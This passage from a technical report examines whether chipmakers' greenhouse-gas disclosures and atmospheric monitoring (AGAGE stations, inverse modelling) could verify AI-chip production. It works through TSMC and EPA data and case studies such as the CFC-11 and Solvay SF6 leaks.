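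The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it comes from only three companies, and each company's figures have other explanations. Samsung counted its use of NF3 in its direct emissions for the first time in 2024, so part of its increase came from a change in accounting. HBM made up only about 5 per cent of the DRAM market that year, and Interface itself concludes that ordinary DRAM was the main cause. Memory makers had also cut production during the slump of 2023, so emissions would have risen as ordinary output recovered.

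Interface also conflates two kinds of stacking in its technical explanation. It attributes higher gas use to etching through taller stacks of memory cells, which describes 3D NAND better than HBM. The chips in an HBM stack are made separately and joined afterwards. Each chip needs extra etching for the vertical connections that run through it, a step that typically alternates SF6 with c-C4F8, but otherwise the gas used per wafer should be close to that of ordinary DRAM. Micron says each bit of HBM displaces three bits of conventional memory, so HBM takes more wafers for the same amount of memory. An AI boom could therefore raise a company's emissions just by filling its fabs, without giving the exhaust a distinctive composition.

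### What TSMC's plants report

TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors and publishes direct emissions for several of its subsidiaries. The figures below, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, come from its *Climate-related Information of Listed Companies*.

| Site | Type of plant | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company, mainly in Taiwan | Many fabs, old and new | 1,581,312 | 1,890,106 |
| Shanghai | 200 mm wafers, older chips | 118,141 | 128,580 |
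| Nanjing | 300 mm wafers, mid-range chips | 53,216 | 69,139 |
| Washington State | 200 mm wafers, older chips | 53,723 | 51,898 |
| Arizona | 300 mm wafers, leading-edge chips | not included | 28,793 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 300 mm wafers, mid-range chips | 7,745 | 21,246 |

The Arizona plant is the most useful entry because it is a single site whose output includes Nvidia's AI processors. In 2025 it emitted little more than half as much as the plant in Washington State, which dates from the 1990s and has never made an AI chip. The gap may narrow, since Arizona was still increasing production, but a plant's emissions are a poor guide to how advanced its chips are.

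The quantities are small by mass. A kilogram of CF4 counts as about 7,400 kilograms of CO2, and a kilogram of NF3 as about 17,400. Arizona's total for the year would come to 3.9 tonnes if it were all CF4, or 1.7 tonnes if it were all NF3. The real mixture also includes other process gases and CO2 from burning fuel, in proportions the total does not show.

It also does not show how many chips the plant made. For countries that have no data on gas use, Beu and colleagues give average emissions per square metre of silicon before abatement, including 0.36 kilograms of CF4, 0.15 of NF3 and 0.05 of SF6. All the gases on their list add up to about two-thirds of a tonne of CO2 equivalent per 300-millimetre wafer. At that rate, the Arizona plant's emissions would correspond to about 3,600 wafers a month if it had no abatement, and 36,000 if abatement removed 90 per cent. The averages mix old and new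 factories, so they are too crude to estimate one plant's output. Even with better averages, abatement would still be the largest unknown.

Advanced chips have more layers, which take more gas to make, but EUV machines can reduce gas use because one EUV exposure can replace several rounds of patterning and etching with older machines. A fab that makes fairly advanced chips without EUV machines, as SMIC does, may therefore use more etching gas per wafer than TSMC does for a similar chip.

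TSMC's company-wide statistics do not settle the question. TSMC reports that its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of production were 19 per cent higher in 2024, but it gives the baseline as 2020 in one place and as the previous year in another. It links the rise to more capacity for advanced chips. But the figure mainly reflects energy use, because it includes emissions from generating the electricity that TSMC's fabs buy, which far exceed those from process gases.

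All these plant figures are calculated from the amount of gas consumed. TSMC follows the IPCC's 2019 guidelines, and outside auditors check the result. Kumamoto's calculated emissions nearly tripled in 2025 as the plant expanded production, but this does not independently confirm that air emissions follow output. Beu and colleagues note that the industry considers continuous measurement of emissions too expensive. A verifier who compared a fab's declared production with its declared emissions would be relying on the owner for both figures.

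### The American reporting programme

Plants in the United States have to provide more detail. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program began collecting data in 2010 and, according to Utility Dive, covers 47 categories, including electronics manufacturing. EPA requires a chip plant above the reporting threshold to calculate its annual emissions of each fluorinated gas separately. With such a breakdown, a verifier could compare the ratio of NF3 to CF4 or SF6 at different plants, which a single total in CO2 equivalent does not allow. The program also supplied the data behind most of the IPCC's default factors for gas use, so its data are useful for fabs outside the United States too.

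The programme still exists in law, but its next reports are delayed. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 categories of plant, including electronics. Under that proposal, no industry would have to submit data for 2025 (EPA, 2025). The proposal is not yet final, and EPA has postponed the deadline for 2025 data twice. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it from 31 March to 30 October 2026.

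On 14 October, EPA moved the deadline for 2025 reports again, to 10 March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* gives the agency's reasons: it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments on the proposal, and its reporting software was not ready. Two environmental groups challenged the delay in court eight days later. Reports for 2026 are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025.

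The delay affects TSMC's Arizona fab, the most relevant American plant. TSMC first included the fab in its own inventory for 2025, and a report to EPA for that year could show how much of each gas the company says it releases from a fab making AI processors. If EPA adopts its proposal before March, TSMC may never have to file a report for the plant.

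## How monitoring stations turn gas measurements into regional emissions

Chipmakers base every emission figure they report on their own records of gas use, but air measurements do not depend on those records. The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network of monitoring stations, measures NF3, SF6, CF4 and dozens of other gases several times a day, and scientists use the readings to estimate how much each region emits. The estimates are fairly good for South Korea and much of China, but poor for Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its fabs.

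### Inside the instrument

AGAGE and its predecessors have measured the atmosphere since 1978, at first to track gases that destroy the ozone layer. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) lists ten main stations, all on coasts or mountains. The most useful one for measuring chipmaking emissions is Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. It stands on a 72-metre cliff about 100 kilometres south of the mainland, 500 kilometres from Shanghai and 250 kilometres from the Japanese island of Kyushu.

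The main stations all use an instrument called the Medusa. It passes two litres of outside air through a small trap at about −165 °C. The fluorinated gases stick to the material in the trap, while most of the nitrogen and oxygen flows through. The instrument then warms the trap and collects the gases of interest in a second, smaller trap, leaving behind more of the unwanted ones. Heating the second trap releases its contents in a short burst into a long, thin tube. The tube's lining slows some compounds more than others, so they come out one after another. A mass spectrometer then breaks the molecules into charged fragments and sorts these by weight. The time a compound takes to emerge and the weights of its fragments identify it, and the strength of the signal gives the amount.

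NF3 and CF4 are difficult to trap because they are the most volatile greenhouse gases after methane (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018, *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*). When that paper was written, the Medusa was the only instrument shown to measure NF3 in ordinary air, and only about 20 were running worldwide. At 2016 concentrations, two litres of air hold around 8.5 picograms of NF3, roughly twice the weight of a uranium oxide particle one micrometre across.

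Gosan measures an air sample every 130 minutes, or about 11 times a day. Before and after each sample, the Medusa analyses air of known composition from a cylinder so that scientists can correct for instrument drift. Prinn and colleagues report 20 measurements a day for the network, which probably includes these calibration runs. They consider frequent sampling essential because polluted air may pass a station within hours. Other networks fill flasks once a week, typically at times chosen to avoid local pollution, and so miss most of the pollution a verifier would want to measure.

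The table gives the average concentration of the five gases in 2016 and the typical precision of a single measurement.

| Gas | Global average (ppt) | Precision (%) | Precision (ppt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | 82.7 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| SF6 | 8.88 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| C2F6 | 4.56 | 1 | 0.05 |
| c-C4F8 | 1.56 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| NF3 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column matters most for detecting a plume. CF4 has the best precision as a percentage, but its background is so high that an increase of 0.1 ppt would be indistinguishable from the instrument's ordinary error. The same increase in NF3 would be about seven times the error for that gas.

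### The clean-air baseline

Most of the gas in any sample has been in the air for years and has spread around the world. The concentration in clean air, called the baseline, changes slowly, but the amount above it, called the enhancement, can change from one sample to the next. If clean air contains 1.5 ppt of NF3 and a sample contains 1.9 ppt, the enhancement is 0.4 ppt.

The baseline alone is enough to estimate global emissions, because a gas as durable as NF3 accumulates in the atmosphere. One ppt of NF3 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,600 tonnes, so emissions of 3,400 tonnes a year would raise the average concentration by roughly 0.27 ppt a year. Regional emissions have to be estimated from the enhancements, and any error in the baseline carries over into those.

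Gosan rarely receives perfectly clean air, so Arnold and colleagues took their baseline from Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland. They fitted a smooth curve to the readings taken there when the wind blew off the Atlantic. They then let the baseline at Gosan vary with the direction and height from which the air had entered the region, using 11 categories. Industry emits most of these gases in the Northern Hemisphere, and air mixes slowly across the equator, so southern air contains less of them. In summer, more of Gosan's air comes from the south and the true baseline falls well below the Irish curve, so without the correction the enhancements (readings minus baseline) would look too small.

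### Following the air backwards

To find out where an enhancement came from, scientists use a transport model, a program that calculates how the wind carries and dilutes a gas. Arnold and colleagues used NAME, a model from the UK Met Office. For each hour, it releases 5,000 imaginary particles at the station and traces them backwards through the previous 30 days of weather. The model divides the region into rectangles about 30 kilometres across and records how long the particles in each rectangle spend within 40 metres of the ground, where they could have picked up emissions. This gives a map of how strongly each rectangle could have affected that hour's measurement. The calculation can ignore rain and chemical reactions because the gases last for centuries.

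The height to which surface air mixes is a major source of error. If the gas is confined to the lowest 200 metres but the model spreads it over 400, the model predicts half the true concentration for each tonne released, and the emissions estimated from a given enhancement are twice the true figure. Weather models are least reliable when this mixed layer is shallow, and Arnold and colleagues gave less weight to measurements from those times. They describe their weighting rule as pragmatic, and one of its thresholds, 500 metres, as arbitrary.

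### The inversion

The inversion combines a whole year of measurements and maps in one equation:

y = Hx + e.

Here y is the list of measured enhancements and x is the list of unknown emissions, one for each area. The sensitivity matrix, H, has a row for each measurement and a column for each area. The transport model is used to calculate each entry, which is how many ppt that measurement would rise per unit of gas emitted from that area. The last term, e, is the combined error from the instrument, the model and the division into areas.

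Suppose a station receives air from a nearby region and a distant one. On the first day the wind crosses only the nearby region, and the model gives a sensitivity of 2 ppt for every thousand tonnes it emits a year. On the second day the wind crosses the distant region and then a corner of the nearby one, with sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.4. The enhancements are 1.0 and 0.5 ppt. Leaving out the errors,

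1.0 = 2.0 x_near

0.5 = 0.4 x_near + 0.2 x_far,

so the nearby region emits 0.5 thousand tonnes a year and the distant one 1.5.

An error of 0.1 ppt on the first day would change the estimate for the nearby region by 0.05 thousand tonnes, or 10 per cent. The same error on the second day would change the estimate for the distant region by 0.5 thousand tonnes, a third of the total, because its gas arrives much more diluted. Estimates are also less certain for a region whose air the wind rarely carries to the station, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. Four independent readings halve them, and a hundred reduce them to a tenth. Errors that always point the same way, such as those from a model that always makes the mixed layer too deep, do not average out.

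If the wind never crossed the nearby region alone, only the second equation would be left. Emissions of 0.5 from the nearby region and 1.5 from the distant one would still fit, but so would 1.0 and 0.5, or zero and 2.5. The total could be anywhere from 1.25 thousand tonnes, if all the gas came from the nearby region, to 2.5 thousand tonnes, if it all came from the distant one.

Something similar probably happened in Arnold and colleagues' own results. They estimated that China emitted 8.25 thousand tonnes of CF4 in 2012, about twice their figure for most other years and 74 per cent of the global total. No such jump appeared in the global atmosphere, so they rejected the estimate as very likely spurious. Their best explanation is that the inversion placed emissions too far from Gosan and then had to increase them to match the readings. The stated uncertainty was 2.59 thousand tonnes, too small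 for anyone looking only at that year to suspect a problem.

### What the scientists assume beforehand

An inversion for a real region has many more unknowns than the example. Arnold and colleagues began with about 100 areas and divided them until they had about 150, concentrating on places that seemed to emit a lot and had a strong effect on the station. The measurements cannot determine that many emissions separately, so the calculation also uses a prior estimate for each area, usually from a bottom-up inventory. It looks for the emissions that minimise

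C = (Hx − y)ᵀR⁻¹(Hx − y) + (x − x_p)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_p),

where x_p is the list of prior estimates, R describes the uncertainty of the measurements and the model, and B describes the uncertainty of the prior estimates. The first term grows when the emissions fit the measurements badly, and the second grows when they stray from the prior. Arnold and colleagues also ruled out negative emissions.

The result can depend heavily on how much the scientists trust the prior. In the example, suppose the measurements give 1.5 thousand tonnes for the distant region, plus or minus 0.5, and its government's inventory lists 0.5, plus or minus 0.25. The weighted average is 0.7, plus or minus 0.2. If the region really emits 1.5, including the inventory has made the estimate too low and its uncertainty range too narrow. A verifier therefore shouldn't give much weight to a prior supplied by the state under inspection.

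Arnold and colleagues had little faith in the inventories, so they spread each country's prior emissions evenly over its territory and tested five levels of uncertainty. When they allowed an error of 10 times the prior emission in each grid square, the prior still noticeably affected the CF4 results. At 100 times or more, the results hardly changed, which suggested that the measurements determined them. But allowing larger errors also makes the results more uncertain, especially for distant countries.

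They checked their method on HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant, because its sources are well known. They estimated China's 2012 emissions at 10.7 thousand tonnes, plus or minus 4.6, while an earlier study with three stations had found 8.8, plus or minus 0.8. The two results could easily agree within a margin as wide as 4.6, so it is more reassuring that the central estimates differed by only 22 per cent in 2012 and 10 per cent in 2008.

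The inversion also assumes that emissions stay constant over each calendar year, because there are too few measurements to estimate them over much shorter periods. If every fab in a region closed at the end of June, the annual estimate would fall by only about half. To confirm a shutdown promptly, a verifier would need more frequent estimates, which would require more measurements from more stations.

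### Three sets of NF3 results

Gosan began measuring NF3 only in November 2013, so Arnold and colleagues could estimate NF3 emissions only for 2014 and 2015, although their CF4 series runs from 2008 to 2015. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions*, used eight AGAGE stations and a global transport model to estimate emissions for 2015 to 2021. Weng, An and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021*, used nine stations in China. The table gives their main estimates in thousands of tonnes a year.

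| Area | Stations | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Eight AGAGE | | 1.93 ± 0.58 | | 3.38 ± 0.61 |
| China | Gosan | 1.08 ± 1.17 | 0.36 ± 1.36 | | |
| China with Taiwan | Eight AGAGE | | 0.93 ± 0.15 | | 1.53 ± 0.20 |
| China | Nine Chinese | | | 0.95 (0.82–1.07) | 1.41 (1.28–1.55) |
| South Korea | Gosan | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | | |
| South Korea | Eight AGAGE | | 0.38 ± 0.07 | | 0.65 ± 0.10 |
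| Japan | Gosan | 0.75 ± 0.36 | 0.11 ± 0.39 | | |
| Taiwan | Gosan | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.27 | | |

Measurements from Gosan alone give usefully precise estimates only for South Korea. For China, the uncertainty is larger than the estimate in both years. Liu and colleagues report a much smaller uncertainty for China, and their 2021 figure is close to the one from the Chinese stations. This agreement is fairly strong support for a total of about 1.5 thousand tonnes, although the two studies may define China differently and both rely on transport models and priors.

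For South Korea in 2015, Arnold and colleagues estimated emissions of 0.60 thousand tonnes and Liu and colleagues 0.38, a gap of more than twice the combined uncertainty. Both probably relied mainly on data from Gosan, so much of the difference must come from their models and assumptions. South Korean emissions rose by about 70 per cent by 2021 if measured from Liu and colleagues' starting point, but barely changed if measured from Arnold and colleagues' estimate. A verifier should therefore compare years only within a single, consistent calculation.

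Even within one project, the uncertainty depends on the method. A preliminary version of the study, *Increase in global and East Asia Nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) emissions* (Liu, Sheng and Prinn, 2022), gave global NF3 emissions in 2020 as 2.91 ± 0.23 thousand tonnes. The published version gave a margin of ±0.61 thousand tonnes for 2021.

Liu and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the global increase between 2015 and 2021 to East Asia: 41 per cent to China, including Taiwan, 19 per cent to South Korea and 13 per cent to Japan. Weng and colleagues found that China's emissions rose by 0.65 thousand tonnes between 2017 and 2020, about as much as global emissions did. Adding this to their 2017 figure gives 1.60 thousand tonnes for 2020, so by their estimate emissions must have fallen somewhat in 2021.

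The fastest growth comes from a smaller area, southeastern China. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Modeling of High Global Warming Potential Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases*, used continuous measurements from the Xichong station in Shenzhen and found that the region's NF3 emissions grew by about 40 per cent a year from 2021 to 2023, nearly doubling in two years. CF4 emissions grew by only 6 per cent a year. They think growing demand in the region's chip industry is a likely reason for the rise in NF3.

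They also found that C2F6 emissions peaked in winter, and suggested that chipmaking may be responsible. This is doubtful, because fabs run around the clock all year. Another possible explanation is the wind, which usually reaches Shenzhen from the land in winter and from the sea in summer. The station therefore samples different areas in different seasons, and if the analysis places a source in the wrong location, its emissions could appear seasonal even when they are steady.

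### How finely the maps can be read

Weng and colleagues found substantial NF3 emissions around the Pearl and Yangtze river deltas and in Hubei, where chipmaking is well established. They also found large emissions further north, in Hebei, Henan and Shandong. Each of these areas is a whole province or group of cities, and many kinds of factory could contribute to its total.

South Korea is close enough to Gosan to be mapped in slightly finer detail. Arnold and colleagues found a consistent area of CF4 emissions in the north-west of the country, which they presume come from the chip industry. The NF3 map also showed emissions on the south-east coast, near Ulsan, where a chemical plant makes NF3. If that plant is far enough from the factories that use the gas, its leaks could be an important source, and a verifier who assumed every cluster of NF3 emissions came from a fab might send inspectors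 to a gas supplier.

The smallest area in these maps is four of the model's grid rectangles, or about 3,300 square kilometres. That is about five times the area of Seoul and big enough to contain a large industrial district. Arnold and colleagues did not trust even this resolution for China or Japan, because the apparent locations of Chinese CF4 emissions moved from year to year and the inversion could not distinguish real changes from errors.

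### The gap between the air and the inventories

Estimates from atmospheric measurements are often much higher than those from industry data. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier research in which the best global inventory of NF3 was only about 35 per cent of the amount these measurements implied. For CF4, the global inventories were up to 50 per cent too low. In seven of the eight years they studied, their own estimate of China's CF4 emissions was more than double the figure in the inventory they used as a prior. Aluminium smelters emit much of that gas.

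When Liu and colleagues wrote, Japan reported its NF3 emissions to the United Nations every year, but China and South Korea did not. Their estimates of Japan's emissions, one from air measurements and one from industrial data, were both higher than the official figure. The trend Japan reported may still be right. Its inventory shows a fall of 63 per cent between 2013 and 2015, and the Gosan estimates also fall steeply between 2014 and 2015, but they are too uncertain to confirm the trend.

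South Korea's total looks high compared with the example fab in the previous section, which released half a tonne of NF3 a year after abatement. It would take 1,300 such fabs, far more than South Korea has, to emit the 650 tonnes that Liu and colleagues found for 2021. Even without abatement, it would take 65. Either real fabs release much more NF3 than the example assumes, or display factories and chemical plants emit a lot of it too.

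The amount of chipmaking in a country is also an unreliable guide to its emissions. Arnold and colleagues note that Taiwan's chip industry was about as large as South Korea's, but they estimated much lower NF3 emissions for Taiwan. Better abatement in Taiwan could explain the difference. The station's weak sensitivity to Taiwan could also explain it, since the 2015 estimate's margin of error, 0.27 thousand tonnes, allows for considerable emissions.

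These gaps make regional measurements a useful check on a country's declared total. If a country reported only a third of the NF3 emissions estimated from several stations' measurements, other countries would have good reason to ask why. The measurements alone could not show whether the unreported gas came from an undeclared fab, a broken scrubber or a display factory.

### Which chipmaking regions the stations cover

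The table combines the stations that Prinn and colleagues listed in 2018 with those in the later Chinese studies. The ratings are rough and refer to regional totals.

| Region | Most useful stations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Gosan | Good |
| Eastern and southeastern China | Gosan, Shangdianzi, other Chinese stations, Xichong | Good with the Chinese data, fair without |
| Western and central Europe | Mace Head, Tacolneston, Jungfraujoch, Monte Cimone | Good |
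| Japan | Gosan, Hateruma, Cape Ochiishi | Poor for NF3 |
| Taiwan | Hateruma, Gosan | Poor |
| US West Coast | Trinidad Head, La Jolla | Fair |
| Arizona, Texas, New York | None nearby | Very poor |
| Israel, Singapore | None nearby | None |

The Chinese stations greatly improve estimates of China's emissions, but China controls them. A verifier checking China might therefore be unable to use their data. Gosan is outside China but still receives plenty of air from its eastern provinces. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* used Gosan's data to estimate that eastern China's HFC-23 emissions fell from 8.0 ± 1.0 to 5.6 ± 0.7 thousand tonnes a year between 2018 and 2023. A station in a neighbouring country can therefore detect a large regional change without the emitting state's cooperation. Gosan is too far from western China to do this there.

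Taiwan is the most serious gap in monitoring for an agreement on AI chips. Hateruma, a Japanese island about 200 kilometres to its east, has a station but no Medusa. If the Medusa is still the only instrument that can measure NF3 in ordinary air, the station closest to most of TSMC's fabs cannot measure the gas they use to clean their chambers. Gosan receives too little air from Taiwan to fill the gap. Arnold and colleagues could conclude only that Taiwan's CF4 emissions were probably below 500 tonnes a year, and they warned that the inversion might have assigned some of those emissions to southern China.

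In Europe, the stations surround the main industrial areas on several sides. Tacolneston, in eastern England, regularly receives air from the Continent, according to the University of Bristol's *Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE)*. Coverage is much thinner in the United States. Trinidad Head, in northern California, is suitable for estimating emissions from the West Coast, and Mace Head sometimes receives traces from the eastern United States after they cross the Atlantic, but both stations are of little use for estimating emissions from TSMC's plant in Arizona.

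Arnold and colleagues expected that two stations on opposite sides of an area would show the location of emissions far better than one. For Taiwan, that could mean installing one Medusa instrument at Hateruma and another on the Chinese coast or on an island in the Taiwan Strait.

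## Whether air measurements can find a single plant

Air measurements have helped to expose individual factories. But in the two best-documented cases, the measurements only narrowed the source to an area, and investigators needed other evidence to identify the factories. Those factories also released far more gas than a modern fab should. When researchers in Germany looked for NF3, they detected very little.

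### A banned gas in eastern China

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in refrigerators and insulating foam. It destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol required countries to stop making it by 2010. Its concentration in the air had been falling since the 1990s, but after 2012 it fell more slowly, which suggested that emissions had risen somewhere.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used readings from Gosan and Hateruma to look for the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Hateruma has no Medusa, but CFC-11 is so much more abundant than NF3 that simpler instruments can measure it. They found by inversion that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60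 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because too few stations near other likely sources measure often enough.

Shandong and Hebei together are about the size of Germany, so nobody could have picked out a factory from the map, and people on the ground had to find the plants. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2018 that foam makers in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. According to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*, the Chinese authorities later said they had destroyed several illegal CFC-11 plants, which the atmospheric research had helped uncover.

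CFC-11 emissions from eastern China then fell to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, some 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017. Measurements of two related gases supported the view that factories had been making new CFC-11, rather than old foam simply leaking it. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process also produces some CFC-12. The region's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 had been higher than expected after 2013, and they fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. That timing would be expected if production stopped first and the new foam kept leaking.

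A verifier looking for a fab would have much weaker evidence. The extra CFC-11 weighed 14,000 times as much as the half-tonne of NF3 that the earlier example fab released in a year with working abatement, and 700 times as much as the 10 tonnes it would release without any. Making new CFC-11 for foam was also illegal everywhere, so a large new source was suspicious, whereas fabs, display factories and gas suppliers all release NF3 legally.

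### The SF6 factory at Bad Wimpfen

Industry Decarbonization reports that the success in China encouraged the German Environment Agency to fund similar research on SF6. Power companies use SF6 as an insulator in switchgear, and German manufacturers used to fill soundproof windows with it. In 2020, researchers from Goethe University in Frankfurt noticed unusually high SF6 readings at their Taunus Observatory, on a mountain near the city.

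Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues, in *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, combined measurements from 22 European sites for 2020 to 2023. One area in south-western Germany stood out every year. They estimated that a box around it, about 130 kilometres on each side, accounted on average for 37 per cent of the country's SF6 emissions. With so many sites, they could estimate emissions every three months instead of every year.

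They also repeated the calculation without some of the German stations. *Climate Neutrality by 2050* (Engel and Meixner, 2026), a report for the German Environment Agency, gives the results for the box in tonnes of SF6 a year.

| Stations used | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 ± 16 | 35 ± 13 | 32 ± 12 | 29 ± 11 |
| Without Taunus and Karlsruhe | 36 ± 20 | 37 ± 19 | 38 ± 19 | 25 ± 15 |
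| Without any in Germany | 32 ± 24 | 47 ± 20 | 41 ± 18 | 2 ± 17 |

Without the German stations, the source practically disappeared from the 2023 results. The estimate for Germany as a whole changed little, at 102 ± 21 tonnes compared with 89 ± 15 from the full network. Stations in neighbouring countries may therefore be enough to estimate a country's total emissions but not to locate a large plant inside it.

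Even the full network gave imprecise estimates. The model treats emissions as uniform within each grid cell, which is about 25 kilometres across. After the inversion, it reproduced only 45 per cent of the pollution events at Taunus and underestimated the highest peaks, so Meixner and colleagues suspect that the true emissions were higher. However, a second model, which used fewer German stations, estimated that a similar box emitted only about half as much in 2020 and 2021.

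Some of the blurring is deliberate. Engel and Meixner discard measurements taken when the wind is below 1.5 metres a second or the mixed layer of air is shallower than 200 metres, because local sources may dominate them. This makes sense for estimating regional totals, but a search for one nearby plant would need those measurements, since its plume is most concentrated in calm, shallow air.

Meixner and colleagues linked the emissions to a factory by checking what was in the box. It contains the only plant in Europe that makes and recycles SF6, at Bad Wimpfen, about 120 kilometres from the Taunus Observatory. The plant belongs to the Belgian chemical company Solvay, which they did not name. Their estimate for the whole box is 30 tonnes a year, a figure journalists later used for the plant alone. EDGAR, a global emissions inventory, attributes 6 tonnes to the box in 2023, mostly based on where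 people live. If that is about right, the plant's share would be nearer 23 tonnes.

Solvay had reported 56 kilograms for 2023. Industry Decarbonization found that the company had reported exactly 60 kilograms for most years from 2014 to 2022, and that it had measured the emissions in the first year and calculated them afterwards. Solvay reported 310 kilograms for 2024.

Nobody would have found the plant by comparing Germany's declared SF6 total with the total estimated from air measurements. Germany reported 113 tonnes for 2021 and 88 for 2022, and the inversion gave 118 and 93. The totals were close even though the official inventory left out the plant's large leak. Most of the reported SF6 was an estimate of how much escapes when people throw away old soundproof windows. Meixner and colleagues think that estimate was too high, which roughly offset the missing leak.

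In the same inventory, semiconductor production accounted for 3.8 per cent of Germany's reported SF6 emissions in 2022, or about 3.3 tonnes from all German fabs combined. That is roughly a tenth of the emissions the inversion found in the box around Bad Wimpfen.

### From the map to the company

In June 2023, the researchers told the environment ministry of Baden-Württemberg, the state where the plant stands, about their suspicion. The ministry invited them to present their results in February 2024. In later correspondence quoted in Kontext Wochenzeitung's *Treibhausgas-Skandal bei Solvay*, Andreas Engel, who led the Frankfurt team, wrote that the reaction had disappointed him. He had expected the authorities to offer help, for example with modelling how gas would spread from the suspected plant, or by approaching Solvay.

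As late as November 2025, the ministry maintained that nobody could trace the emissions to a particular plant, because many companies in the Stuttgart district used SF6. After the broadcaster ZDF and the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on the case, it conceded that only Solvay could be the source, according to Obermaier and Stahl in *Staatsanwaltschaft Stuttgart ermittelt zu Treibhausgas-Leck*. The head of the regional authority said that talks with the company and the Frankfurt team, and the work of an independent testing institute, had left almost no doubt that the site released far more SF6 than Solvay had reported.

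Solvay told reporters that it had taken "all necessary, scientifically based measures" to assess and monitor the situation, but did not disclose how much gas had escaped, according to osna.fm's *Suspected Leak of Powerful Greenhouse Gas Detected in Southern Germany*. The ministry said the gas came from many points in a complicated plant. By September 2025 Solvay had cut the emissions by 86 per cent, but they still exceeded the limit the authorities had set. German air-pollution rules allow 15 grams of SF6 an hour, or about 130 kilograms a year. If the plant had been emitting 30 tonnes a year before the cut, about 4 tonnes a year remained.

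Solvay went to court to challenge the order to reduce its emissions. In December it agreed with the state on a five-month trial, until mid-May 2026, during which it would look for leaks and reduce emissions further. By January, prosecutors in Stuttgart were investigating possible air pollution and neglect of supervision, though not yet against any named person. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, which had filed a criminal complaint, then sued the regional authority for refusing to publish the agreement, as it explains in *Geheimdeal mit Chemiekonzern Solvay nach Klimagas-Skandal*. In late September 2026 Solvay had still not completely closed the leaks, according to Spiegelsberger (2026), in *Nach Protest gegen Solvay*, published by another environmental group, the Umweltinstitut München.

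More than five years passed between the first high readings and the ministry's admission, even though the country had its own stations and its officials could enter the plant. The ministry first argued that the region had many users of the gas. This turned out to be wrong in this case, but the same argument would be much harder to refute for a region with several fabs and a display factory.

### A source nobody has identified

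Air measurements have so far traced emissions of halon-2402, a gas once used in fire extinguishers, to a region but not to a single plant. The Montreal Protocol has banned its production since 2010 but still allows essential uses of recycled stocks. Choi, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Unidentified Halon-2402 emissions in East Asia are driving the global trend*, used measurements from Gosan to estimate the region's emissions from 2008 to 2023. Most other AGAGE stations recorded only background air or occasional small increases, while pollution events at Gosan became stronger and more frequent. In recent years, East Asia accounted for most of the world's emissions, with particularly sharp increases in Japan and around Vladivostok in Russia.

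The halon-2402 emissions coincide with petrochemical plants, ship-repair yards and places where armed forces dismantle equipment. Choi and colleagues therefore think the gas is escaping from old stocks and that nobody is making more. That is plausible, but sixteen years of data have not been enough to identify a particular yard or base, because the area contains many possible sources, some of them military. At Bad Wimpfen, researchers could trace SF6 emissions to a company because the area had only one SF6 factory.

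### Six samples of NF3

The Taunus Observatory is also the first place in Germany to measure NF3 regularly. Engel and Meixner report that a Medusa has done so since February 2023, usually with a precision of about 1.5 per cent. The background rose from 3.3 ppt to 4.0 ppt in the first two years, in line with the worldwide trend.

The readings rose clearly above that background on only three occasions, in six samples out of several thousand. Two samples on 5 May 2023 were about 0.3 and 0.5 ppt above it, three were high on a single night in January 2024, and one in March 2025 was about 0.4 ppt above it. The air had come from no consistent direction, and Engel and Meixner considered the events too few for a reliable estimate of emissions. For comparison, 18 per cent of the SF6 data at the same observatory counted as polluted, with some peaks more than 10 ppt above background.

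They conclude that NF3 sources are small in the region the observatory is sensitive to. That region may not include Germany's main fabs most of the time. The largest cluster is in Dresden, about 385 kilometres to the east, where GlobalFoundries, Infineon and Bosch make chips. Infineon's plant in Regensburg is about 300 kilometres away, and Bosch's in Reutlingen about 200. Winds in Germany blow mostly from the west, so they usually carry Dresden's air away from the observatory.

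German fabs use NF3. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bezug von Schwefelhexafluorid deutlich gesunken*, a report on official statistics, says suppliers delivered 168.4 tonnes of it in 2025, mainly to the chip industry. The German Environment Agency calculated that 0.02 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent escaped in 2024, which is about 1.2 tonnes of the gas, or less than one per cent of deliveries. The quiet record at Taunus fits this figure, but would probably look much the same if the fabs in Dresden released several times as much.

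### How quickly a plume thins out

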